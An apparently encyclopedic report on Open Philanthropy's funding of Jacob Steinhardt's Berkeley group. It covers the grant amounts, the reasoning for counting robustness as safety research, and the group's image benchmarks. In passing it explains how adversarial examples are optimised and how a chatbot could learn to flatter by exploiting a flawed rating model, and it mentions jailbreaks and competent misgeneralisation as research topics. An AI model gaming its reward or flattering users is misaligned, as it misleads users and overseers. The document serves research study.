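# Open Philanthropy's grants to Jacob Steinhardt's UC Berkeley group for machine learning robustness research

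## The grants and what each one paid for

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, has supported research in Jacob Steinhardt's machine learning group at the University of California, Berkeley, since about 2019. Its grants in all fields since 2014 total more than $4 billion, according to *Event Recap*, Ohio State's account of a session on research funding. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and others pay them. A main source of the money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy each keep a public database of awards.

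Steinhardt is an assistant professor of statistics and of electrical engineering and computer sciences. He founded and runs Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems, according to his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He previously worked for OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, according to a biography from Schmidt Sciences, another funder. In a guide for fellowship applicants, Open Philanthropy listed his lab, along with teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among the groups working on AI alignment, the problem of building systems that reliably try to do what their designers intended.

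Robustness is how well a model keeps working on inputs unlike its training data, including inputs designed to fool it. A dictation program that works in a quiet office and still works in a noisy kitchen is robust to background noise.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a phone app trained to identify birds from summer photographs might be used in January, when there is snow on the branches and some of the birds have changed plumage. Researchers call test inputs in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution if they don't.

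An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. A spammer who writes "fr3e m0ney" to get past a mail filter has made one by hand. For image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures, researchers automate the search. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe this search as an optimisation problem in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Given a model f, a clean picture x with the correct label y, and a wrong label y′, the attacker distorts x into a new picture x′ that makes the loss ℓ(f(x′), y′) as small as possible. A parameter ε controls the size of the distortion. The loss measures how far the model's output is from y′, so a small loss means the model gives the wrong label with high confidence. Kang and colleagues require that a person would still label x′ as y, and they call the attack unforeseen if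 the designer of the defence did not know of it.

Open Philanthropy groups research on out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs under reliability, and treats it as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

### The five awards

Five awards went to Steinhardt's group or bought computing for it.

| Date | Amount | Term | Recipient | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | $2,351 | None stated | Daniel Kang, Jacob Steinhardt, Yi Sun and Alex Zhai | Technology costs of studying robustness, especially to unforeseen adversaries |
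| December 2019 | $1,111,000 | Three years | UC Berkeley | Students' work on robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences and other areas |
| March 2022 | $1,443,540 | Three years | Hofvarpnir Studios | A compute cluster for Steinhardt's lab, with shared use |
| Unclear | $100,000 | None stated | Jacob Steinhardt | Operational support for the lab |
| May 2025 | $2,587,634 | Three years | UC Berkeley | Purchase of computing for AI safety research |

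The December 2019 grant is the main one for robustness. Open Philanthropy wrote that Steinhardt would use it to pay for students' research on "robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences" and "other areas of machine learning", which left him free to spend the money on almost anything in his field. Value learning means getting a system to work out what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal. Aggregating preferences means combining many people's differing wishes into one decision. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* uses the same wording, and neither organisation published a split between the topics. The grant averages about $370,000 a year.

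The smallest payment was for $2,351 of technology costs, which Open Philanthropy agreed to reimburse under a contractor agreement with Kang, Steinhardt, Sun and Zhai. It expected their study to speed up progress in "adversarial, worst-case robustness", meaning a model's performance on the most damaging input an adversary can find. The agreement's date is unclear, but it is probably from 2019 or a little earlier, because Kang, Sun and Steinhardt were publishing on the subject by May 2019. Open Philanthropy said it does not usually publish pages for contractor agreements, so it could have made other small payments of this sort that have no public record.

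Two grants for computing total $4,031,174, or 77 percent of the money from the five awards in the table. The first, dated March 2022 in Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*, went to Hofvarpnir Studios, which was to create and maintain a cluster for the lab. Open Philanthropy wrote that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, another Berkeley safety group, would also use it. The second grant was nearly 80 percent larger and went directly to the university in May 2025, about when the first grant's three years ended. Steinhardt and his graduate students share the computing it funds with unnamed "UC Berkeley affiliates", according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*.

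Neither computing grant's description mentions robustness, and by the time the cluster was in use the group was working on much else. The Schmidt Sciences biography that accompanied a 2023 fellowship lists interpretability, truthfulness, reward hacking (a system's exploiting flaws in the goal it was given) and forecasting among Steinhardt's subjects, but not robustness. The 2023 and 2024 papers listed on ML Anthology's page *Steinhardt, Jacob* include studies of how language models process false demonstrations and of the internal workings of an image model. Some of the computing may have been used for robustness experiments, but the grant descriptions don't show how much.

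Open Philanthropy made the remaining grant, $100,000 for operations, to Steinhardt himself. It described the lab as one that "specializes in research on how to align machine learning systems" but didn't name a more specific research topic. The grant's date is also unclear.

The five awards total $5,244,525. The two that mention robustness total $1,113,351, about 21 percent of that. The five-award total overstates what the group received, since other researchers used the cluster and still others share the computing bought in 2025. As a measure of spending on robustness, the two-award total could be too high, because the main grant also covered value learning and preferences, or too low, if robustness experiments ran on the cluster.

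### Other grants nearby

Open Philanthropy recommended one more award, $53,983 over two years to UC Berkeley, for a forecasting course that Steinhardt developed with Danny Hernandez and Yan Zhang. Open Philanthropy had invited applications for courses on topics close to its grantmaking. Good Ventures dates the award to August 2021 and lists it under forecasting. The award does not belong in a total for robustness research.

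Also in August 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $87,829 to UC Berkeley for Aditi Raghunathan's postdoctoral research on adversarial robustness, with the aim of making AI safer. (It updated the amount in July 2023.) This grant is harder to classify, but it is best left out of the total for Steinhardt's group because Open Philanthropy did not mention him in describing it. Raghunathan was a postdoc in Berkeley AI Research, a large laboratory to which Steinhardt also belongs, and ML Anthology lists a 2023 paper on auditing language models that the two wrote with Erik Jones and Anca Dragan. Neither connection shows that she was a member of his group. Counting the grant would raise the sum for awards explicitly for robustness by 8 percent, to $1,201,180.

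Open Philanthropy recommended $330,000 over three years for David Wagner, another Berkeley professor, to study adversarial robustness, and there is no such doubt about that grant. Wagner's grant is easy to confuse with Steinhardt's because both are grants to the university and their stated aims overlap.

### Which papers the money supported

A grant that pays for students' time is hard to trace to particular papers. The best public evidence is in the acknowledgements, where authors name their funders, often using initials to show who received which funding. A grant from December 2019 cannot have paid for work finished that July, but it may or may not have supported a paper from 2020. A missing credit is only weak evidence that a grant didn't contribute, because authors forget to name funders, conference papers have limited space, and a grant that supports one student frees other money for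 the next.

Some papers clearly identify the grants that funded them. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, credits an Open Philanthropy award and a National Science Foundation grant with funding the project, and lists individual authors' fellowships separately. The work came largely from Stanford, not from Steinhardt's group.

Funding credits for the Berkeley group's papers are less complete. ImageNet-A, released in July 2019, is a set of unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Its name and categories come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test classifiers. Kang and colleagues first released their paper on unforeseen attacks in August 2019. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, followed in June 2020 and compares methods for coping with distribution shift.

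| Work | First release | Timing against the December 2019 grant | Funders the authors credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | July 2019 | Five months before | National Science Foundation, "in part" |
| *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* | August 2019 | Four months before, with a later revision | Open Philanthropy (Kang, Sun, Steinhardt); National Science Foundation (Kang, Sun, Hendrycks); Simons Foundation (Sun) |
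| *The Many Faces of Robustness* | June 2020 | Six months after | National Science Foundation only, in the August 2020 version |

Only the paper on unforeseen attacks credits Open Philanthropy, and Kang and colleagues did not specify which grant. The $2,351 agreement is the most likely candidate, though this is an inference. Kang, Sun and Steinhardt were all parties to it, and Open Philanthropy described its subject as robustness to "unforeseen adversaries", a phrase in the paper's title. A grant for Steinhardt's students at Berkeley would have been an unusual source of support for Kang, who was at Stanford, or Sun, who was at Columbia.

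Two facts make the match less certain. First, the credit appears in a revision that cites work from 2020. The main grant had begun by then, so Steinhardt's part of the support could have come from it. Second, $2,351 would probably have covered only a fraction of the computing at commercial rates. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on adversarial examples so that the models would learn to resist them (adversarial training), and for the larger pictures they used machines with eight high-end graphics processors each. Kang and Sun did part of the work at OpenAI, which may have paid some of the cost.

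The research was already under way when Open Philanthropy recommended the main grant of $1,111,000 in December 2019. In May of that year, the same five authors had released a related study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which looked at whether a defence against one kind of alteration helps against others.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* fits the dates of the main grant, but the grant does not appear in its acknowledgements. In the August 2020 version, Hendrycks and colleagues credited only National Science Foundation Frontier Award 1804794, which Kang and colleagues had also listed as Hendrycks's support. The version published in the proceedings of a computer vision conference in 2021 has no acknowledgements. Steinhardt was one of thirteen authors. The grant may have paid for some of his time or a student's, but there is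 no public evidence that it did.

Open Philanthropy did fund Dan Hendrycks, the paper's first author, through a separate programme for PhD students, the Open Phil AI Fellowship. It chose him in 2020, when he was a second-year student advised by Steinhardt and Dawn Song. The class had ten fellows, chosen from more than 380 applicants. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* dates the grant for the class to May 2020 and puts it at about $2,300,000 over five years, an average of $46,000 per student per year. At that rate, the main grant's $370,000 a year would have supported about eight students, or fewer after university overheads.

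Hendrycks also held a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks*. With two fellowships, he may have needed little or no money from Steinhardt's grant. If so, less of the grant would have gone to the robustness papers he led than its stated purpose suggests. He and his co-authors did not mention the Open Philanthropy fellowship in August 2020 either, perhaps because the payments had not yet started.

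Other students of Steinhardt's also held Open Phil AI Fellowships. Frances Ding, whom he advised with Moritz Hardt, was in the 2020 class and worked on the reliability of machine learning systems. Meena Jagadeesan, advised by Hardt, Michael I. Jordan and Steinhardt, is listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class*; she studied the economic and social effects of machine learning. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable, so their stipends are part of its ties to the group but cannot be counted as spending on robustness.

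## Why Open Philanthropy counted robustness as AI safety research

Open Philanthropy published almost no reasons for the December 2019 grant. It called the research "relevant to potential risks from artificial intelligence and machine learning" and listed the students' topics. Any account of its thinking is therefore a reconstruction from its guide for fellowship applicants, its write-ups of similar grants, and a talk by Daniel Dewey, the programme officer who investigated the grant. These sources explain why the organisation valued robustness research in general, but not what persuaded Dewey about Steinhardt's proposal.

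### The reliability argument

Open Philanthropy gave its fullest argument in the fellowship guide. It expected AI systems to become much more capable than any group of people, and saw a reasonable chance of this within a few decades. It then asked how those systems could fail to do what their designers intended if developers built them with today's general methods.

Open Philanthropy counted robustness as AI safety research partly because machine learning systems can be unreliable. Training adjusts a model until it performs well on a particular set of examples, but in use it is likely to encounter distribution shifts or adversarial examples. Good performance in training doesn't limit how badly it can behave in those cases. The harm depends on how much people have entrusted to the system. A failure in a bird app is a nuisance, but a failure in a system running a chemical plant could kill people.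 Open Philanthropy thought failures could be especially harmful if they led a system to learn its objective incorrectly.

Suppose a company trains one model to predict how people will rate a chatbot's replies, then trains the chatbot to earn high predicted ratings. If the rating model, trained only on ordinary replies, wrongly predicts high ratings for unusual ones such as pages of flattery, the chatbot will learn to flatter. The rating model's failure on unfamiliar inputs will have given the chatbot a bad goal that nobody wrote down.

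The guide's three broad categories were reliability, reward learning and interpretability. Reward learning means getting a system to learn complex goals that nobody can write down directly. Open Philanthropy illustrated the danger with a system told to maximise the money in a bank account, which might commit crimes to do it. Interpretability means making a model's internal workings open to inspection, so people can judge whether to trust it. Steinhardt's main grant covered two of the categories, since value learning is a form of reward learning.

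The guide mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so this version is later than the grant, but the view is older. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Dewey named reward learning and reliability as the technical priorities. He said that developers train systems in a small subset of the situations the systems will eventually face, and need to be sure that behaviour won't change dramatically in the others. A year earlier, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky had listed robustness to large changes in a model's inputs, or at least detection of those changes, among the problems worth working on.

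Much of this framing appeared in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Steinhardt co-wrote. The paper divided the risk of AI accidents into five research problems, one of them robustness to distribution shift. Its example was a cleaning robot that learns its methods in an office and then uses them on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous. The main concern was silent failures, in which a system makes bad decisions without any sign that something is wrong. In a 2016 post of the same name, Karnofsky recommended the paper as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be "most excited to fund".

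### Robustness grants to other universities

Open Philanthropy gave more detail about its reasons for a $100,000 gift to Stanford University, which supported machine learning security research by Professor Dan Boneh and his PhD student Florian Tramèr. Dewey investigated that gift too. Open Philanthropy had three main reasons: it considered Tramèr a very strong student who was already doing excellent work, it expected excellent security research to be very important for AI safety, and it thought more money would give the field "a small nudge" in a direction it liked. It also explained that security research tests how models perform in the worst case, which it saw as a promising way to ensure that they do the right thing generally.

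A further set of three-year grants paid for adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

| Researcher | University | Amount | Description published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | $730,000 | Good Ventures |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
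| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
| Robin Jia | University of Southern California | $320,000 | Open Philanthropy |

These five grants total $3,140,000, nearly three times Steinhardt's main grant. Jia's grant also covered performance on out-of-distribution inputs. Open Philanthropy was evidently funding a research area, and Steinhardt's group was one of several recipients.

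Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, a write-up of a grant of $1,337,600 over four years from 2017, is the best guide to what it hoped to get from such grants. Liang listed robustness to adversarial attacks first among his possible topics. He thought that he could make measurable progress, and that the resulting principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy noted that it would be much harder to evaluate whether the principles helped with those risks. It also disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising, but preferred to leave his directions open and discuss them over time. Its stated goals for grants of this kind included technical progress, training younger researchers, and establishing AI safety as a field.

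Dewey said he emphasized people because a funder trying to influence the long-term future gets little feedback on whether it is helping, but can at least measure whether a field is growing. A field also needs professors who can take on students. Steinhardt's grant fits that plan well, since it had the same investigator as Liang's, was of similar size, and paid for students to work on a loosely defined set of topics. On this reading, Open Philanthropy could have considered the grant a success even if the image benchmarks had proved unimportant, as long as the students stayed in the field.

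### Steinhardt's own case

Steinhardt himself put less weight on image classifiers. In a 2019 overview of alignment research, he described two routes to out-of-distribution robustness: making a system work properly in more situations, or making it less certain in unfamiliar ones. The second route matters because a system that detects its own uncertainty can request help or choose a safe action. He thought existing methods of estimating uncertainty were too poor to support such decisions.

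By 2022 he was using "robustness" to mean both making systems less likely to fail in new situations and predicting when and how they will fail. Predicting a failure can be useful even when nobody knows how to prevent it, since an operator who expects a model to do badly can choose not to use it.

He also argued then that robustness matters most when a model produces something complex, such as a computer program, a passage of text or a sequence of actions. One reason was that these outputs can do much more damage than a wrong label on a picture. A faulty coding model might write a program that doesn't run, or one that deletes every file in the user's home directory, and an error rate alone would not distinguish the two. His other reason was that some important failures occur only with complex outputs. He gave the example of objective misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that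 produces good behaviour in one setting and bad behaviour in another, and a single label is too simple to reveal such a goal.

### From mislabelled pictures to wrong goals

The weakest step in the reliability argument is the one from a classifier that mislabels a picture to a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. A system with a bad goal might make no mistakes about the world, so better image recognition would not correct the goal. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 report on whether to enter the field, contains a version of this objection. According to the report, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two prominent writers on AI risk, feared that a very intelligent system would intensely pursue the flawed goal it had been given, not that it would misunderstand what people want.

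Amodei and colleagues also separated the two problems. They grouped distribution shift with cases where the designer has specified the correct objective and the system would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, and reward hacking with cases where the objective itself is wrong. A simple model in Steinhardt's 2019 overview shows the difference. An agent has beliefs P about the world and a value function V, which scores outcomes, and it chooses the action a with the highest expected value, E<sub>P</sub>[V | a]. Robustness research mainly addresses errors in P, and reward learning addresses errors in V. If V is wrong, correcting P may only help the agent pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

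The separation is less clear when V is itself a trained model, as in the chatbot example, because V can then fail outside its own training distribution. Steinhardt called the resulting danger "competent misgeneralization" in *Measuring and forecasting risks*, written for a 2021 Open Philanthropy call for proposals. In such cases, a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its model of rewards, values or ethics doesn't, so it skilfully pursues the wrong goal.

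FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, defended the connection on similar grounds in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It argued that vulnerability to attack causes serious problems for existing alignment proposals, because many of them use one model to train or supervise another. A system trained to get high scores from a second model is rewarded for finding inputs that the second model scores wrongly, which is what a human attacker looks for. FAR.AI thought this was less of a problem for systems that only imitate human examples, because they are trained to match those examples rather than to raise a score.

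*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defends the connection more broadly. It pairs particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems, and concludes that some methods for handling a shift can also achieve a safety goal. Where the definitions match, researchers can adapt methods from either field for use in the other. This is a good reason for researchers in each field to read the other's work, but they would still have to test directly whether a method that reduces errors on photographs also keeps a reward model accurate.

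Dewey and Steinhardt both favoured robustness research but acknowledged limits to what image errors could reveal. Dewey showed his audience a picture of a panda altered to fool a classifier. He called this fragility a good, simple example of a system not doing what its operators want, but "not a full picture" of misalignment. Steinhardt wrote that most benchmarks for distribution shift test individual classifications, whereas the largest risks come from "failures of complex, coherent policies", a policy being a system's rule for choosing actions. His examples of existing benchmarks included ImageNet-A and *The Many Faces of Robustness*, both from his own group.

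The argument is therefore stronger for research on reward models and on systems that take actions than for research on image classifiers. Image research was still a reasonable place to begin in 2019, since it was cheap and gave clear measurements, and students who learned its methods could apply them in other areas. But a lower error rate on unusual photographs is not, by itself, evidence that a system will pursue the right goal.

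People also disagree about whether robustness research needs philanthropic money. Some researchers told Dewey that alignment problems were so closely tied to making AI useful that developers would solve them along the way. FAR.AI wrote that people in AI safety had often assumed this about adversarial robustness, but that even the most advanced systems of 2023 remained vulnerable. Dewey was unsure how hard alignment would be, but thought an early start was worthwhile. He considered it acceptable if the problems turned out to be easy and Open Philanthropy had built a field it didn't need.

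### Steinhardt as an adviser to his funder

Steinhardt had advised Open Philanthropy for years before it funded his group. In its 2015 report, Open Philanthropy named two scientific advisers with whom it had often discussed AI informally: Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The report draws on Steinhardt's opinions several times, including his argument that machine learning had made more progress at acquiring knowledge than at acquiring appropriate goals.

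He was still an adviser the following year, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016) listed him among four Open Philanthropy technical advisers who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy later said that many topics in its fellowship guide came from advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. Steinhardt was the only one of those four at Stanford, so he probably helped to shape the guide. He also had a tie to another grantee, Percy Liang, who supervised his doctorate, according to a 2025 biography on a Singapore government site. Two technical advisers whom Open Philanthropy did not name reviewed Liang's grant.

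Open Philanthropy did not mention any of this on its page for the 2019 grant, and it is unclear whether Steinhardt was still advising it by then. Under Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, grant investigators must report relevant relationships internally, and decision-makers consider them before approving an award. The organisation did not rule out such grants because its investigators have strong connections in their fields, and a ban would make it miss some of its best opportunities. The policy may have been different in 2019.

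Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that the organisation's closest technical advisers might be reinforcing its views in an "echo chamber". To counter this, its staff sought conversations with 35 AI researchers outside their circle, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than expected, though a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

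Steinhardt had helped form Open Philanthropy's belief in robustness research, so that belief lends little independent support to his own. Their relationship was public knowledge and is not evidence that the grant was bad.

### What the funder asked for later

In the 2021 call for proposals, robustness remained only as a narrower topic within Steinhardt's section on measuring risks, not as one of the four research directions. Steinhardt asked for realistic shifts that go beyond a model's early training data or on which larger models do worse, and especially for tests of text generation, robotics and other tasks involving coherent behaviour. He wanted problems that could grow as AI improved, but larger models were generally doing better on the existing benchmarks. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, which records $14,459,002 in awards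 from April 2022, lists only two recipients under measuring and forecasting risks, David McAllester and Michael Wellman.

Robustness became prominent again in 2025, when Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. The areas were divided into five groups, the first of which was "adversarial machine learning". By then the concern was language models, including agents that carry out long tasks. In this research, one team tries to make a system obey a safety specification with very high reliability, and another searches for cases where it doesn't. The topics included jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent, and alternatives to adversarial training, which had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals.

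Open Philanthropy told applicants for the jailbreak topic that it wanted inputs that make a model competently pursue an undesirable goal. It did not want inputs that merely confuse a model, because it expected incompetent failures to become rarer as models improved. An image benchmark like those of 2019 and 2020 would not have qualified, because misclassifying a photograph is an incompetent failure. Open Philanthropy also preferred failures that arise by accident to those an attacker provokes.

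The organisation has also continued to fund work on deliberate attacks since its change of name. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* describes a Coefficient Giving award for research on language models whose safeguards can fail under adversarial or unexpected prompts. The work concerns a form of adversarial training that alters a model's internal representations instead of its inputs. As an example of the danger, the university describes a person using a manipulated model to help make powerful explosives.

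## Image benchmarks for natural distribution shift

Steinhardt's group built several benchmarks from real pictures that nobody had altered to cause mistakes. Dan Hendrycks was first author of the two main papers. Steinhardt chaired the committee for Hendrycks's Berkeley dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), in which Hendrycks classed both papers under reliability, a heading Open Philanthropy also used. Like Steinhardt, Hendrycks distinguished withstanding a change in the inputs from detecting one.

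### Photographs that fool a standard classifier

ImageNet-A tests how well an image classifier handles natural distribution shift. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes where a mistake would be egregious, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded photographs of each class from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, then ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They deleted any picture that the classifiers got right in even one of ten crops, and any picture for which either version gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each misclassification at most 15 times. Graduate students then picked out the clear images. For dragonflies, the first filter cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the second cut them to 1,452, and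 the students selected 80. The finished set has 7,500 images.

These pictures were selected because ResNet-50 gets them wrong, so its score is little evidence of a wider problem, but other classifiers failed too. DenseNet-121, which has a different design and wasn't used in the filtering, got about 2 percent right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 percent right on normal photographs of the same classes. People can still recognise the objects. Hendrycks and colleagues put their graduate students' accuracy at about 90 percent.

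Many of the errors came from backgrounds and colours. Classifiers associated snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

Most popular remedies did little. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17 percent, and adversarial training lowered that to 1.68 percent. Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images as well as the originals, reached 7.3 percent at best. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images reached 11.4 percent. Changes to the network's design helped more. A version of ResNet-152 with redesigned internal blocks scored 22.4 percent, and DeiT-base, one of the then-new vision Transformers, scored 28.2 percent.

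That pattern is a reason for caution about what ImageNet-A measures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted ImageNet-A scores against ordinary accuracy and found a sharp bend at the level of ResNet-50. Weaker models scored near chance, while above the bend each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They concluded that filtering against one model can produce a test that is hard mainly for models of that generation.

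The companion set, ImageNet-O, tests whether models can detect unfamiliar objects. Its 2,000 pictures show things outside all 1,000 classes, such as a Tyrannosaurus, for which the nearest class is triceratops. A good classifier should have low confidence in any label it gives them. Hendrycks and colleagues kept pictures that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, then measured how well a model's confidence separated them from normal ones. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 16.7 percent for random guessing and 100 percent for perfect separation. ResNet-50 scored 16.2 percent and DeiT-base scored 24.8 percent. Steinhardt's second route to robustness, in which an uncertain system asks for help, depends on a kind of separation that these models could barely make.

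### Changing one thing at a time

In ImageNet-A, lighting, background, pose and clutter all vary at once, so a low score doesn't show which of them caused the errors. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al.) introduced four datasets with more specific shifts.

ImageNet-R, short for ImageNet-Renditions, contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's collectors were told to include only photographs, so a classifier trained on it has seen few such images. A cartoon of a lighthouse keeps the lighthouse's shape but not its texture, so ImageNet-R can help test the texture bias hypothesis, which holds that classifiers rely too much on surface texture.

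StreetView StoreFronts is the most controlled of the four. It contains pictures of shopfronts from Google StreetView, which a classifier must sort into 20 types of business. The training set has 200,000 pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changes only the camera, the year or the country. A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2 percent on unseen pictures from the training source, 28.6 percent on pictures from the old camera, 27.7 percent on pictures from 2017, 28.3 percent on pictures from 2018, and 56.7 percent on pictures from France.

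This design rules out the camera and the year as major causes of error, which a mixed test couldn't do. It is less precise about France, because countries differ in many ways at once. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed different architecture and storefront designs, and the language on the signs may matter too.

DeepFashion Remixed applies the same method to photographs of clothes. Its eight shifted test sets vary the size of the garment in the picture, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom. Because a photograph can show several garments, the benchmark uses mean average precision, for which higher is better. The score fell from 77.6 on in-distribution images to an average of 55.1 on the shifted sets. Scores on the shifted sets varied widely, with 73.0 for large garments and 39.4 for small ones.

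Real Blurry Images is a set of 1,000 naturally blurred photographs from Flickr. It is a check on ImageNet-C, an earlier benchmark by Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that adds artificial noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures. If a method helps with artificial blur but not real blur, the artificial test is misleading.

### DeepAugment and the error rates

Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed a new data augmentation method, DeepAugment. Most augmentation methods edit a picture directly, for example by rotating it or adding noise. DeepAugment passes the picture through a network that outputs another image, and distorts the result by altering the network. They used two such networks, one built to compress images and one to sharpen them. The alterations are picked at random for each picture and include setting some of the network's weights to zero, reversing their signs,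 and changing the signals between layers. The resulting picture is strangely coloured or smeared, but the object is still recognisable. The classifier trains on these pictures along with the clean originals.

The researchers often combined it with AugMix, an earlier method of theirs that mixes several simple edits of the same picture. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 with various changes and for a larger network.

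| Model | Error on ordinary images (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| With pretraining on ten times more labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| With adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| With AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points and left the error on ordinary images almost unchanged. Pretraining on ten times more data cut the error on renditions by only 1.1 points. The gap between the two columns is a poor measure of robustness. The adversarially trained model has the smallest gap in the table, 43.5 points, only because it does so badly on ordinary images.

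The gains did not extend to the other controlled datasets. On storefronts in France, AugMix lowered the error from 56.7 to 55.4 percent, but the three other augmentation methods, including DeepAugment, raised it. Hendrycks and colleagues could keep each copy of the storefront data for only 30 days, so they could test only augmentation on it. It is unknown whether larger models or more data would have helped. On the clothing pictures, pretraining gave the best average score under shift, 58.3, and also raised the ordinary score to 80.8. No method helped on every shift, which Hendrycks and colleagues took as a reason to stop treating robustness as a single quantity that one benchmark can measure.

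Pretraining generally helped little, but one result looks like an exception. ResNeXt-101, a large classifier, had an error rate of 57.5 percent on ImageNet-R. After pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures labelled by hashtag, its error rate was 24.2 percent, far below anything in the table. But people post drawings, toys and tattoos on Instagram, and nobody had removed them from the training pictures. If the model had trained on many such images, ImageNet-R was not a new distribution for it, and the result shows the value of relevant examples more than robustness to unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues could not settle this without examining the training pictures. Taori and colleagues raised the same doubt and asked the creators of the Instagram dataset for more information.

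The ambiguity also limits the claim, in the abstract of *The Many Faces of Robustness*, that the new method outperforms models pretrained on 1,000 times more labelled data. It did so on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C, but the billion-image model did much better on ImageNet-R.

### Do gains on synthetic tests carry over?

Hendrycks and colleagues were partly answering an earlier version of Taori and colleagues' paper, which had appeared online in late 2019. Several of Taori's colleagues on the paper were also at Berkeley, including Ludwig Schmidt, whose robustness research Open Philanthropy has funded too. Taori and colleagues argued that robustness to synthetic shifts, which researchers create by editing images, mostly does not carry over to natural ones. If they were right, researchers had learned little about how classifiers would fail in use from years of work on artificial noise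 and blur.

Their argument depends on separating robustness from accuracy. A better classifier usually does better on every test, so a higher score under a shift may reflect nothing special. Taori and colleagues took 78 standard models and fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted images from its accuracy on ordinary ones. They then defined effective robustness as

ρ = acc<sub>2</sub> − β(acc<sub>1</sub>),

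where acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on ordinary images and acc<sub>2</sub> accuracy on shifted ones. A positive ρ means that a model does better under the shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They also required a useful method to raise acc<sub>2</sub> itself, since a method can raise ρ simply by making the model worse on ordinary images.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. One of the main natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect a new ImageNet test set by the original procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial examples. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not work consistently.

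Hendrycks and colleagues replied with results from their new datasets. Data augmentation clearly helped on ImageNet-R, which is a natural shift in the sense that artists and toymakers, not researchers, produced the differences. Every method that helped with the artificial corruptions also helped on Real Blurry Images, a result they called a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

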